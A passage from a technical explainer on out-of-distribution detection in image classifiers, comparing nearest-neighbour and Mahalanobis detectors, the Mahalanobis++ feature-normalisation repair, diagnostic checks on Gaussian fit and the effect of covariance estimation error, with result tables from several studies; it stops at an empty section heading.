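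The chosen values of $k$ are large compared with the classes. For CIFAR-100, $k=200$ is 40% of a class's 500 training images. ImageNet has roughly a thousand images per class, so at $k=1{,}000$ the ball must contain about as many examples as a whole class, and the score is much less local than the name "nearest neighbour" suggests. These choices also depend on a clean reference set, because bad examples can change which $k$ works best.

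### What "assumption-free" leaves in place

Sun and colleagues describe their detector as "distributional assumption free", but it still needs three things.

A nearest-neighbour detector needs a distance that reflects how different two inputs are. The gain from normalisation shows how much the choice of distance matters. Multiplying one feature by 100 and refitting leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged, because the covariance changes with the feature, but in an unnormalised kNN search that feature would dominate the distance. High dimensions add a further difficulty because neighbour-distance scores can concentrate, meaning that the differences between points become small relative to the scores themselves. *CFOF* (2019) derives conditions under which this happens.

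With a sensible distance and enough data, kNN picks up the shape of a cluster without a covariance matrix. In the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the point $(0,2)$ was more abnormal than $(3,0)$ despite being closer to the mean. With 10,000 reference examples and $k=10$, the typical kNN score is about 0.75 for $(0,2)$ and 0.08 for $(3,0)$, so kNN ranks the two points the same way as the Mahalanobis distance.

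The second requirement is that the density changes smoothly. Near a sharp edge, part of the ball lies outside the ID region, so the estimate is too low. Zhao and Lai prove that no method can remove this error everywhere unless the edge's location is given. In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) also have to rule out normal regions with thin ridges or outward-pointing cusps, because no amount of data would be enough to recover them.

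Finally, the reference set has to cover the ID region. A food classifier may handle candlelit photographs well, but a kNN detector is likely to flag them if the reference set has none. Adding a few examples may not fix this. If the reference set contains 30 candlelit photographs and $k$ is 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new candlelit photograph must lie outside that group, so the score can stay high.

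### The optimality theorem

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding the kNN distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses estimated densities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of OOD inputs at test time. The classifier accepts an input if its probability of being ID is at least a chosen level $\beta$.

The proof needs a density for the OOD inputs, which nobody knows. Sun and colleagues assume that it is a constant $c_0$ wherever the ID density is below a cutoff, and zero elsewhere. In other words, OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense ID region. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input in the sparse region is ID is

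$$P(\text{ID}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p(z)+\varepsilon c_0}$$

This is at least $\beta$ exactly when $p(z)\ge \beta\varepsilon c_0/\big((1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\big)$, and the theorem uses that value as the cutoff. Substituting the kNN estimate for $p(z)$, with the exponent $m-1$ for normalised features, turns the condition into a limit on distance:

$$r_k(z)\le\left(\frac{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)\,k}{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c\,n\,c_0}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

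In practice $\varepsilon$ and $c_0$ are unknown, so the formula can't supply the threshold, which still has to come from calibration data.

The theorem is a weaker argument for kNN than it may look, because it takes the kNN density estimate as given and doesn't show that the estimate is accurate for a particular reference set. The same algebra would work for any density estimate, including a Gaussian one. The theorem supports flagging inputs where the ID density is low, but it doesn't show how best to estimate that density.

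The assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly is also a strong one. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly and symmetrically around 2. A density threshold that flags everything more than 2 from the mean catches half of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 4.6% of the ID inputs. Flagging only values above 2 would catch the same half with 2.3% false alarms, but a detector that uses only ID density can't do this, because the density is the same on both sides of the mean. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), which includes this work, presents the theory as a complement to the experiments, which can cover only a finite number of OOD datasets.

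### The 2022 results

The experiments supported kNN more strongly. The table gives Sun and colleagues' FPR95 figures for CIFAR-10, in per cent. The Gaussian score on the contrastive network is SSD+, which applies Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features.

| OOD test set | Gaussian, ordinary training | kNN, ordinary training | Gaussian (SSD+), contrastive training | kNN, contrastive training |
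|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.24 | 27.97 | 1.51 | 2.42 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.73 | 18.50 | 6.09 | 1.78 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.02 | 24.68 | 33.60 | 20.06 |
| Textures | 23.21 | 26.74 | 12.98 | 8.09 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 83.50 | 47.84 | 28.41 | 23.02 |
| Average | 37.94 | 29.15 | 16.52 | 11.07 |

With ordinary training, the Gaussian detector did better than kNN on three of the five test sets, but worse on average because it did so badly on the other two. Subject matter doesn't explain the pattern, since LSUN and iSUN both contain scene photographs and the Gaussian detector accepted 68% of LSUN and 6% of iSUN. With contrastive training, kNN did better on every test set except house numbers, where both detectors made few errors. It also did better on the near-OOD inputs from CIFAR-100, accepting 38.83% of them compared with 45.50% for the Gaussian detector.

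The gap was much wider on ImageNet, where the average FPR95 with contrastive training was 38.47% for kNN and 63.24% for SSD+. Sun and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian per class becomes less plausible as the number of classes and the complexity of the data grow. This may partly explain the gap, but Müller and Hein reversed the ranking in 2025 by applying L2 normalisation to the Mahalanobis score as well. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, kNN beat the Mahalanobis score on all four test sets, with FPR95 ranging from 7.30% to 56.46%, compared with 17.56% to 84.12%.

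For a classifier trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, kNN's average FPR95 was 54.68%, far better than the Mahalanobis score's 87.43% and slightly better than the 56.48% of ODIN, a score based on the classifier's outputs. Its lead over ODIN came entirely from textures, where kNN's FPR95 was 10.90% and ODIN's was 50.23%. On the other three test sets, which contain plants and scenes, kNN averaged 68.9%, worse than both ODIN (58.6%) and the simplest baseline (66.6%), which flags inputs whose highest class probability is low. For such a classifier, these figures favour kNN over an unnormalised Gaussian score, but not over every other kind of detector.

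### Other non-parametric detectors

Kernel density estimation is the closest relative of kNN. Where kNN fixes the number of examples and measures how large a ball they need, a kernel estimate fixes the size of the region and measures how much of the data falls in it:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n h^m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{z-z_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the kernel function centred on each example, often a Gaussian, and $h$ is its width. The same width is used in dense and sparse regions, whereas the size of the kNN ball changes with the local density.

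*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) describes the local outlier factor (LOF) as an input's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, divided by the average distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. A value near 1 indicates a normal input. Dividing by the neighbours' distances helps when clusters differ in density. Suppose examples lie about 0.1 from their neighbours in a tight cluster and about 1 apart in a loose one. An input 0.5 from its neighbours in the tight cluster has a LOF of about 5, while an ordinary member of the loose cluster has a LOF of about 1. A kNN score would rank the ordinary member as more abnormal.

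A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the bulk of the reference data and scores an input by which side it falls on and how far it is from the boundary. An isolation forest builds many trees that split the data at random values of randomly chosen features. It scores an input by how few splits are needed to separate it from the rest of the data, without using distances.

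Sun and colleagues ran all of these detectors except kernel density estimation on the features of their contrastive CIFAR-10 network. They also tested LODA, which combines histograms of random one-dimensional projections, and a principal component analysis (PCA) detector, which responds to large deviations in low-variance directions. The table adds the Gaussian SSD+ result for the same network.

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
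|---|---|---|
| kNN | 11.07 | 97.93 |
| Gaussian (SSD+) | 16.52 | 97.15 |
| PCA | 37.26 | 83.13 |
| LOF | 40.06 | 93.47 |
| One-class SVM | 52.27 | 65.16 |
| Isolation forest | 65.49 | 76.98 |
| LODA | 76.38 | 62.59 |

Non-parametric detectors therefore vary in quality. The Gaussian detector beat every alternative to kNN in this comparison by a wide margin, so dropping the Gaussian assumption doesn't guarantee better detection.

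Some of the gaps may come from the settings. Sun and colleagues gave the one-class SVM a very wide kernel, $\exp(-d^2/512)$ for two vectors a distance $d$ apart. Unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so if the SVM received normalised features, every kernel value lay between 0.992 and 1. With so little variation, the boundary is close to a single large ball, which is a poor fit for ten separate classes. The isolation forest has a more basic problem with network features, because each tree tests an input on only a handful of the 512 features. Gu and colleagues point out that random splitting is likely to neglect many features in high dimensions.

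The ranking also changes with the data. Gu and colleagues compared similar detectors on a large collection of synthetic benchmarks, without a neural network and with the outliers already mixed into the data. They counted a detector as failing on a benchmark if a strict statistical test did not show its AUROC to be better than chance. The isolation forest failed least often, on 55.2% of the benchmarks, followed by the averaged version of kNN on 56.5%. LOF failed on 60.2% and the one-class SVM on 72.2%.

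On three real datasets with more than 600 dimensions, LOF beat averaged kNN by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. On two datasets with about 30 dimensions, kNN did better, scoring 97.80% to LOF's 80.97% on cancer data and 98.32% to LOF's 94.50% on radar measurements of the ionosphere.

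## Checking whether the Gaussian model fits, and repairing it

A Gaussian detector can work well on one network and badly on another, and you can't tell which from the network's accuracy. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers that classify ImageNet photographs. SwinV2-B labels 87.1% of test images correctly and ViT-B-augreg 84.5%, but with the Mahalanobis score, FPR95 is 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for ViT-B-augreg. The OOD images came from NINCO, a test set that Müller and Hein helped build. Its creators removed images of ImageNet classes from it.

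They attribute the difference to how well the class Gaussians fit the features. Their analysis provides five checks that an engineer can run without collecting real OOD examples.

### Comparing feature lengths with simulated ones

In many dimensions, a Gaussian produces vectors of nearly equal length. The squared length is a sum with one term per direction, and when many independent terms contribute, the high and low ones largely cancel. Let $\lambda_j$ be a class's variance along direction $j$ and $\mu_j$ its mean along that direction. Then the squared length has

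$$\text{mean}=\sum_{j=1}^{D}(\lambda_j+\mu_j^2),\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_{j=1}^{D}(2\lambda_j^2+4\mu_j^2\lambda_j)$$

If the directions contribute similar amounts to the squared length, its mean grows in proportion to $D$ and its standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt D$. For the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B, with $\lambda_j=\mu_j=1$ throughout, the squared length would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so about 95% of the vectors would have lengths between 43.6 and 47.0. In two dimensions, the squared length would average 4 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it would hardly be concentrated.

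The effect is weaker when a few directions hold most of the variance. Rather than relying on a rule of thumb, it is therefore safer to draw random vectors from each fitted class Gaussian and plot their lengths beside the real ones. When Müller and Hein did this for SwinV2-B, the simulated lengths barely varied, while the real lengths varied widely within classes. The average real lengths also differed more between classes than the Gaussian model predicted. For ViT-B-augreg, the real lengths were roughly what a Gaussian would produce.

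The result can change between versions of the same network, so the check is worth repeating after an update. ViT-B-augreg2 starts from the same pre-trained weights as ViT-B-augreg, but its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and different image augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its feature lengths vary widely. With the Mahalanobis score, its average FPR95 over five OOD test sets is 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for ViT-B-augreg.

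### Drawing quantile plots

A quantile plot shows whether the features have Gaussian tails. To make one, we subtract each example's class mean from its feature vector, project the result onto one direction and divide by the standard deviation. We then sort the values and plot them against the values a standard Gaussian would give at the same ranks. Gaussian data follow the diagonal, while heavy tails make the ends of the plot bend away from it. For example, the 99.9th percentile of a standard Gaussian is 3.09, so an observed value of 5 at that rank would lie far above the diagonal.

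Müller and Hein plotted the features along three directions for each network. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, while those of ViT-B-augreg were close to Gaussian.

These plots pool all the classes, so heavy tails can appear even if every class is Gaussian. In the earlier example of two classes with variances 1 and 9, about 1.3% of the centred values lie more than three pooled standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a single Gaussian. The cause is the shared covariance, since each class is Gaussian. Separate plots for a few large classes would distinguish this problem from non-Gaussian classes. It also helps to plot some low-variance directions, because the Mahalanobis distance magnifies deviations there.

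### Measuring how far class covariances differ

The third check tests the assumption of a shared covariance directly. For each class $c$, compute

$$A_c=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

where $\hat\Sigma_c$ is the class's own covariance and $\hat\Sigma$ the shared one. Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a direction given by a unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top A_c u$ is then the amount by which the class's variance differs from 1. The deviation score squares this number and averages it over all directions, which has a closed form:

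$$\mathbb E_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big]=\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2)+\mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{D(D+2)}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The last step is to average over the classes. Müller and Hein found averages of 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for ViT-B-augreg. The square root of this average is the typical relative difference between a class's variance in a given direction and the shared variance, which is about 51% for SwinV2-B and 22% for ViT-B-augreg.

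Sampling error also contributes to the score. Even if all classes were Gaussian with exactly the same covariance, the score would be about $2/n$ for classes of $n$ examples. This is 0.0016 for ImageNet's roughly 1,280 images per class but 0.1 for classes of 20, so a score of 0.1 on such small classes is not evidence against the model.

The deviation score can show that an assumption fails, but not how much the failure matters, so a high score doesn't always mean poor detection. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, scores 0.23 and EVA02-B, a vision transformer, scores 0.21, both nearly as high as SwinV2-B. But the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 on these two networks is 25.0% and 25.5%, about the same as on ViT-B-augreg.

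### Relating the score to feature length, and trying synthetic images

The remaining checks test the detector's behaviour. The fourth is to plot each input's Mahalanobis score against the length of its feature vector. On SwinV2-B, long vectors got high scores and short vectors got low ones, whether the image was ID or OOD. The detector was partly measuring length, so it accepted OOD images with short feature vectors.

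Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the NINCO feature vectors while leaving the ID ones unchanged. FPR95 fell to zero when they doubled the vectors' length. The detector accepted every OOD image as ID when they shrank the vectors to about half their original length, and still did when they shrank them to zero.

A vector of zeros can look normal to the Gaussian model. Random variation alone gives an ordinary ID vector in 1,024 dimensions a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from its class mean. The zero vector lacks this variation, and its score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the nearest class mean. If that distance is well below 1,024, the zero vector looks more normal than most real ID images.

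Whether ID or OOD images have longer feature vectors varies between networks. Sun and colleagues found that ID images had longer vectors. On many of the networks Müller and Hein examined, NINCO images had longer vectors than ImageNet images, while noise images had shorter ones. Length alone is therefore an unreliable OOD signal.

The fifth check uses plain-colour and noise images, which are easy to generate. They often activate the network weakly, producing short feature vectors. Müller and Hein used 17 such tests from earlier work and counted a test as failed if FPR95 was at least 10%. The Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of the 17 on SwinV2-B and 14 on ViT-B-CLIP, a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images. Failing on such easy inputs is a clear warning, but passing is weak evidence of a good detector. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the detector passed all 17 tests but had an FPR95 of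 69.9% on NINCO.

### What a failed normality test shows

Another way to check the fit is with a formal statistical test. Sun and colleagues applied the Henze-Zirkler test, which compares a set of vectors with a multivariate Gaussian, to the features of each class. The test rejected normality at the 0.05 level, which they give as a reason to avoid Gaussian detectors. They report this in a footnote and don't say how far from Gaussian the features were.

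A normality test rejects when exactly Gaussian data would rarely look like the observed data. The rejection does not measure the size of the departure, and with a large enough sample even a tiny departure leads to one. For example, kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, equals 3 for a Gaussian, and its standard error in a sample of $n$ is about $\sqrt{24/n}$. If a feature's true kurtosis is 3.1, the difference of 0.1 is less than half a standard error with 500 examples, so a test would usually miss it. With 50,000 examples, it is 4.6 standard errors, and a test would almost always reject normality. The practical effect on this one feature is negligible, since about 5.1% of its values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, instead of 5.0%.

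However, a departure that is harmless in one feature can make detection much worse when it affects all the features at once. Suppose a class has 1,024 independent Gaussian features, and all of an image's deviations from the class mean are multiplied by a single random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.09. Each feature on its own still has a kurtosis of only about 3.1. But the factor raises or lowers all the deviations together, so their variations no longer average out in the squared Mahalanobis distance. The standard deviation of the squared distance rises from 45 to about 190, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs rises from about 1,100 to about 1,350. For OOD inputs with a shift that adds 200 to the squared distance, FPR95 rises from about 1% to about 70%.

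Plots of single features would barely show this problem, while comparing real and simulated lengths would make it obvious. So a failed normality test is a reason to run the other checks, but not enough reason to give up on a Gaussian detector.

### Normalising the features before fitting

Müller and Hein propose a simple repair, Mahalanobis++, which L2-normalises the feature vectors, as the kNN detector does. It estimates the Gaussians' class means and shared covariance from the normalised reference vectors, and normalises each new input's feature vector before scoring it. The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune.

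A two-dimensional example shows why this can help. Suppose the feature vectors of a class point nearly along the horizontal axis, and their angles have a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6°). Their lengths have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The fitted Gaussian then has standard deviations of about 5 horizontally and 1.1 vertically. An OOD input at $(0,1)$ points vertically, but its squared distance is only about $(10/5)^2+(1/1.1)^2\approx 4.8$. This is below the 95% limit of about 6, so the detector accepts it. After normalisation, the ID vectors form a small cluster around $(1,0)$. The OOD vector is then about ten standard deviations away in the vertical direction alone, so the detector flags it.

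Normalisation also makes the classes' covariances more alike. If two classes have the same spread of angles but one has vectors twice as long, that class has four times the variance across the main direction, so no shared covariance can fit both well. Dividing each vector by its length removes this difference.

On SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced the deviation score from 0.26 to 0.12, moved the quantile plots closer to the diagonal, and made the link between score and original length much weaker. The detector's false alarms also came from more classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images, the rejected images belonged to 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after. If every class were equally likely to cause false alarms, the number would be about 900, so some classes still fit worse than others.

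Normalised vectors can't be exactly Gaussian, because they all lie on a sphere. But a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat, so a class whose vectors point in similar directions can still be close to Gaussian.

Normalizing feature vectors to unit length discards the information in their lengths. If an OOD input's feature vector points in the same direction as a typical ID vector but is three times as long, the two become identical after normalization. When a network's feature lengths already behave as the Gaussian model predicts, normalization helps little, and the length information may be worth keeping.

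### Results on 44 ImageNet networks

Müller and Hein tested the repair on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets. Normalisation reduced the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped on 41 of the 44 networks. kNN averaged 48.9%. The normalised Mahalanobis detector beat kNN on all 44 networks, and the unnormalised one beat it on 35.

The table compares eight of the networks, all pre-trained on image collections larger than ImageNet's standard training set. The last three columns give the average FPR95 in per cent.

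| Network | Deviation score before | Deviation score after | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 54.3 |
| ViT-B-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1 | 30.4 | 45.0 |
| ViT-B-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B-CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 35.6 |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 31.2 |
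| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 26.7 | 40.0 |

On ViT-B-augreg, where the Gaussian model already fits, the plain Mahalanobis detector accepts fewer than half as many OOD images as kNN, and normalisation makes it slightly worse. On SwinV2-B, the plain detector performs about as well as kNN, and with normalisation it beats kNN by 13 points. An engineer who compared only the plain detector with kNN on SwinV2-B might wrongly conclude that Gaussian detectors don't suit the network.

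Normalising is a sensible default because it rarely does much harm. It made three networks worse, by at most 2.9 points, and improved many others by more than 10. Two of the three use the augreg recipe. The third is an ordinary ResNet-50, whose FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on the near OOD datasets but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on the far ones.

Averaged over all 44 networks, FPR95 fell from 62.5% to 52.9% on near OOD inputs and from 29.1% to 23.0% on far ones, while kNN averaged 69.5% and 35.1%. Most of the test sets contain some images of ImageNet classes, which the benchmark wrongly counts as OOD. On NINCO, which doesn't have this problem, FPR95 fell by more, from 53.8% to 42.9%.

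The relative Mahalanobis score improved less with normalisation: its average fell from 41.8% to 38.9%. After normalisation, the plain score was slightly better even on near OOD inputs, at 52.9% compared with 53.3% for the relative score. Subtracting a background distance therefore adds little on these networks once the features are normalised.

Normalisation also made the detector more reliable on synthetic images. Of the 39 networks with published results, 19 passed all 17 tests with normalisation, up from 4 without it. But ConvNeXt-B, when trained only on ImageNet, still failed 15 tests, down from 16.

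Average FPR95 also fell on smaller datasets, from 33.8% to 24.5% over five CIFAR-10 networks and from 52.5% to 44.1% over eight CIFAR-100 networks. Across these networks and four contrastively trained ones, kNN had a lower FPR95 than Müller and Hein's method in 3 of 17 CIFAR comparisons, by at most 1.3 points, although they write that their method beats kNN in every case. On ImageNet, they used $k=1{,}000$ for every network, so tuning $k$ for each one might have narrowed the gap.

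### Why the 2022 and 2025 comparisons disagree

In 2022, Sun and colleagues found that kNN's FPR95 was 25 points lower than that of the Gaussian detector SSD+ on a contrastively trained ImageNet ResNet-50. But when Müller and Hein tested the same kind of network, their normalised Gaussian detector had an FPR95 of 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for kNN.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because SSD+ includes it too. The original method, from *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021), divides every feature vector by its length before fitting. This step matters a great deal on contrastive networks, because the training loss compares only the directions of the features and does little to control their length. Without normalisation, Müller and Hein's Gaussian detector had an FPR95 of 95.5% on the contrastive ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues reported 63.24% for SSD+ in 2022, so it seems unlikely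 that they left the step out.

The difference in test sets doesn't explain the gap either. The 2022 study used iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures and two scenery datasets. The 2025 study kept iNaturalist and Textures but replaced the scenery datasets with NINCO, OpenImages-O and SSB-hard. SSD+ scored 57.16% on iNaturalist and 36.37% on Textures, which add up to 93.5. The 2025 detector averaged 26.6% over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O, so its three scores add up to only 79.8. Unless the two studies used very different images from the shared datasets, the 2025 detector must have done better on them on average. It was level with kNN on these three far OOD datasets, where kNN averaged 26.8%. Its overall lead came from the two near OOD datasets, where it averaged 71.3% and kNN averaged 77.3%.

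The covariance estimates are a more likely cause. Müller and Hein used one covariance matrix for all classes. The original SSD method divides the reference set into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, and estimates a separate covariance matrix for each cluster. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, so the classes may or may not have shared a covariance matrix.

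If they did not, the estimates would have been poor. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class would show no spread in roughly 770 directions. Sehwag and colleagues themselves warn that covariance estimates are inaccurate when there are fewer examples than dimensions. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and 512 features, SSD+ trailed kNN by only 5.5 points. But the gap doesn't depend on class size alone, since SSD+ trailed by 6.2 points on a CIFAR-100 network with 500 images per class.

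Using clusters instead of class labels may also have contributed. Müller and Hein reran SSD+ on a contrastive ResNet-50 with k-means clusters but a shared covariance. FPR95 was 66.0% with 100 clusters, 65.7% with 500 and 67.8% with 1,000. These figures appear to be for NINCO, because the results listed beside them for two other networks match those networks' NINCO results. With class labels, the Gaussian detector reached 59.6% on NINCO, and kNN reached 65.8%. Replacing labels with clusters therefore raised FPR95 by about six to eight points, which eliminated the lead over kNN but was far less than the 25-point gap of 2022. Sehwag and colleagues reported that clusters worked better than labels, so the effect may vary with the network or with how the covariance is estimated.

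Separate covariances are the best available explanation, but this is an inference, because neither study reports a test that changes only the covariance and keeps the network, the test sets and the normalisation fixed. Without such a test, the 2022 result is weak evidence against a Gaussian detector with normalised features and a shared covariance. Müller and Hein tested such a detector on four contrastive CIFAR networks. Its FPR95 was lower than kNN's on three of them and 1.3 points higher on the fourth.

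### What normalisation cannot repair

Normalisation fixes problems caused by feature length, but it can't merge separate clusters within a class. If the features of fire engines and pickups point in different directions, the mean of the truck class may fall in an empty region between them, as in the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 10. A quantile plot for the class along the line between the clusters would reveal this by being steep in the middle, because few values lie near the mean, and flat towards the ends.

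The Gaussian mixtures that Müller and Hein fitted to the normalised features of the 44 ImageNet networks did badly, although mixtures should suit classes whose features form several clusters. Their average FPR95 was 56.3%, worse than Mahalanobis++ (34.9%), kNN (48.9%) and even the simple baseline that uses the highest class probability (52.7%). Mixtures beat Mahalanobis++ on the near OOD datasets for only three networks, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. The description of the experiment omits the number of components and whether the components shared a covariance, so the poor results may come from unreliable covariance estimates rather than from using several clusters.

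Corrupted or mislabelled images in the reference set can also produce heavy tails. Normalisation does not remove these images, so the remedy in that case is to clean the data.

When the reference set has no class labels, k-means can supply the groups of examples that the plain Mahalanobis detector needs to compute its means. Sehwag and colleagues trained networks without labels and fitted Gaussians to the resulting clusters. They report that this detector performed about as well as detectors that use labels, and sometimes better.

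Part of its success came from how the Mahalanobis distance weights directions. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the highest-variance directions were the least useful for telling the two apart, and the Mahalanobis distance scales them down. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Ren and colleagues, the high-variance directions were the useful ones, so the benefit of this weighting depends on the features.

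Some data have no natural groups. Sensor readings from a machine whose speed varies continuously, for example, may form a long curve in feature space. K-means will still cut the curve into pieces, and the engineer has to choose how many. With too few pieces, each Gaussian covers empty space beside the curve, and with too many, each has too few examples for a reliable covariance estimate. A kNN detector avoids this choice because it measures distance to the reference examples, which lie along the curve.

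## How the number of examples, dimensions and classes affects the choice

A Gaussian detector can fail even when every class is exactly Gaussian, because it must estimate the covariance matrix from the reference set. The matrix grows with the square of the number of features. For a network with 2,048 features, such as ResNet-50, the detector must estimate 2,048 variances and 2,096,128 covariances.

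ImageNet's roughly 1,280 training images per class are too few to give each class an invertible covariance matrix over 2,048 features. Pooling all 1.28 million images gives about 625 examples per feature, which is plenty to estimate one matrix shared by all classes. Normalising the features, as Müller and Hein do, makes a shared matrix fit better but doesn't change the number of entries to estimate.

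### What too few examples do to the Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a single class is Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, and the detector estimates its mean and covariance from $n$ examples (dividing by $n-1$, as is usual for a covariance). A new ID input then has an expected squared distance of

$$\mathbb E[d(z)]=D\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-1}{n-D-2}$$

The expected squared distance of a new ID input would be $D$ if the true mean and covariance were known. When they are estimated from 200 examples in 100 dimensions, the formula gives about 204 instead of 100. A detector that uses the 95% chi-square limit of 124 therefore rejects nearly all ID inputs. With 2,000 examples, the expected squared distance falls to about 105.

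The inflation comes from inverting the matrix. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from 200 examples range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A deviation of 1 adds about 12 to the squared distance along the direction with the smallest estimate but only 0.3 along the one with the largest, so underestimates increase the distance more than overestimates reduce it.

The scores of the reference examples don't show this problem. They average 99.5 because the detector fitted the covariance to those same examples, and with $n=200$ none of them can exceed 198. A typical new ID input therefore looks more abnormal than every reference example.

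A threshold set on a held-out calibration set brings the false-alarm rate back under control. It can't repair the ranking of inputs, which also suffers. When $n$ and $D$ are both large, estimation error multiplies the average score by about $1/(1-D/n)$ and the spread of ID scores by about $1/(1-D/n)^{3/2}$. The extra distance of an OOD input grows only as fast as the average, so relative to the spread it shrinks by a factor of

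$$\sqrt{1-D/n}$$

The detector keeps 95% of its separation with ten examples per dimension, 71% with two, and none with one. For example, suppose a shift in 100 dimensions adds 50 to the true squared distance of OOD inputs. With a correctly calibrated threshold, FPR95 is about 10% if the covariance is known, 11% if the detector estimates it from 2,000 examples, and about a third if it estimates it from 200.

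### Simulations and real features

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, argue that network features have too many dimensions for reliable Gaussian estimates. They simulated two Gaussian classes with 1,000 training points each. In 1,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 50%. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares an input's local density with that of its neighbours, still had an AUROC above 80%.

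The simulation has limited generality, partly because the factor above reaches zero when a class has as many examples as dimensions. The simulated features were also uncorrelated and had equal variances, so Euclidean distance was already the ideal measure. LOF used this distance directly, while the Mahalanobis detector had to estimate it.

The same group extended the work a year later in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022), this time pooling the covariance across the two classes. The Mahalanobis detector again had an AUROC of about 50% with 2,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, but came close to LOF with 20,000 examples.

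They also simulated a single class in 2,000 dimensions and concluded that estimation error makes near OOD inputs indistinguishable from ID ones. Their figures support only the weaker claim that it makes them harder to distinguish. For OOD inputs shifted by 8 standard deviations, the gap between the average ID and OOD distances was 39 standard errors with 5,000 training examples and 154 with 50,000. But the test samples also seem to have grown tenfold, which shrinks the standard errors. Relative to the spread of the distances, the gap rose only from about 0.78 to 0.97, close to what the factor $\sqrt{1-D/n}$ predicts.

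Even with a perfectly known covariance, the gap would be about 1.0 and AUROC about 76%, because the shift adds 64 to a squared distance that already varies by 63 from one ID input to the next. Most of the difficulty in this simulation therefore comes from the 1,999 uninformative dimensions, as in the simulation by Ren and colleagues, and more examples would not remove that difficulty.

Maciejewski and colleagues then compared several distances on real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 (2,048 features) and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 (1,664 features). The table gives AUROC in per cent.

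| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to class mean | 93.00 | 87.38 | 75.21 | 73.29 |
| Per-class variances, no correlations | 86.59 | 86.30 | 85.85 | 69.77 |
| Shared covariance | 91.13 | 78.18 | 81.82 | 65.65 |
| Per-class covariance | 89.33 | 85.91 | 81.31 | 69.42 |
| LOF | 93.00 | 87.22 | 83.46 | 73.36 |

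The shared covariance did worst on both near OOD tasks, although it was estimated more accurately than the other full matrices. It had 50,000 examples, about 24 per feature on the CIFAR-10 network, and should have lost only about 2% of its separation to estimation error. The per-class matrices on CIFAR-100 each had only 500 examples for 1,664 features and still did better. Something other than a shortage of data hurt the shared matrix, such as a poor fit or noise from low-variance directions. Having enough examples therefore doesn't guarantee that a Gaussian detector will work, although having too few can rule one out.

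### Shrinking the covariance estimate

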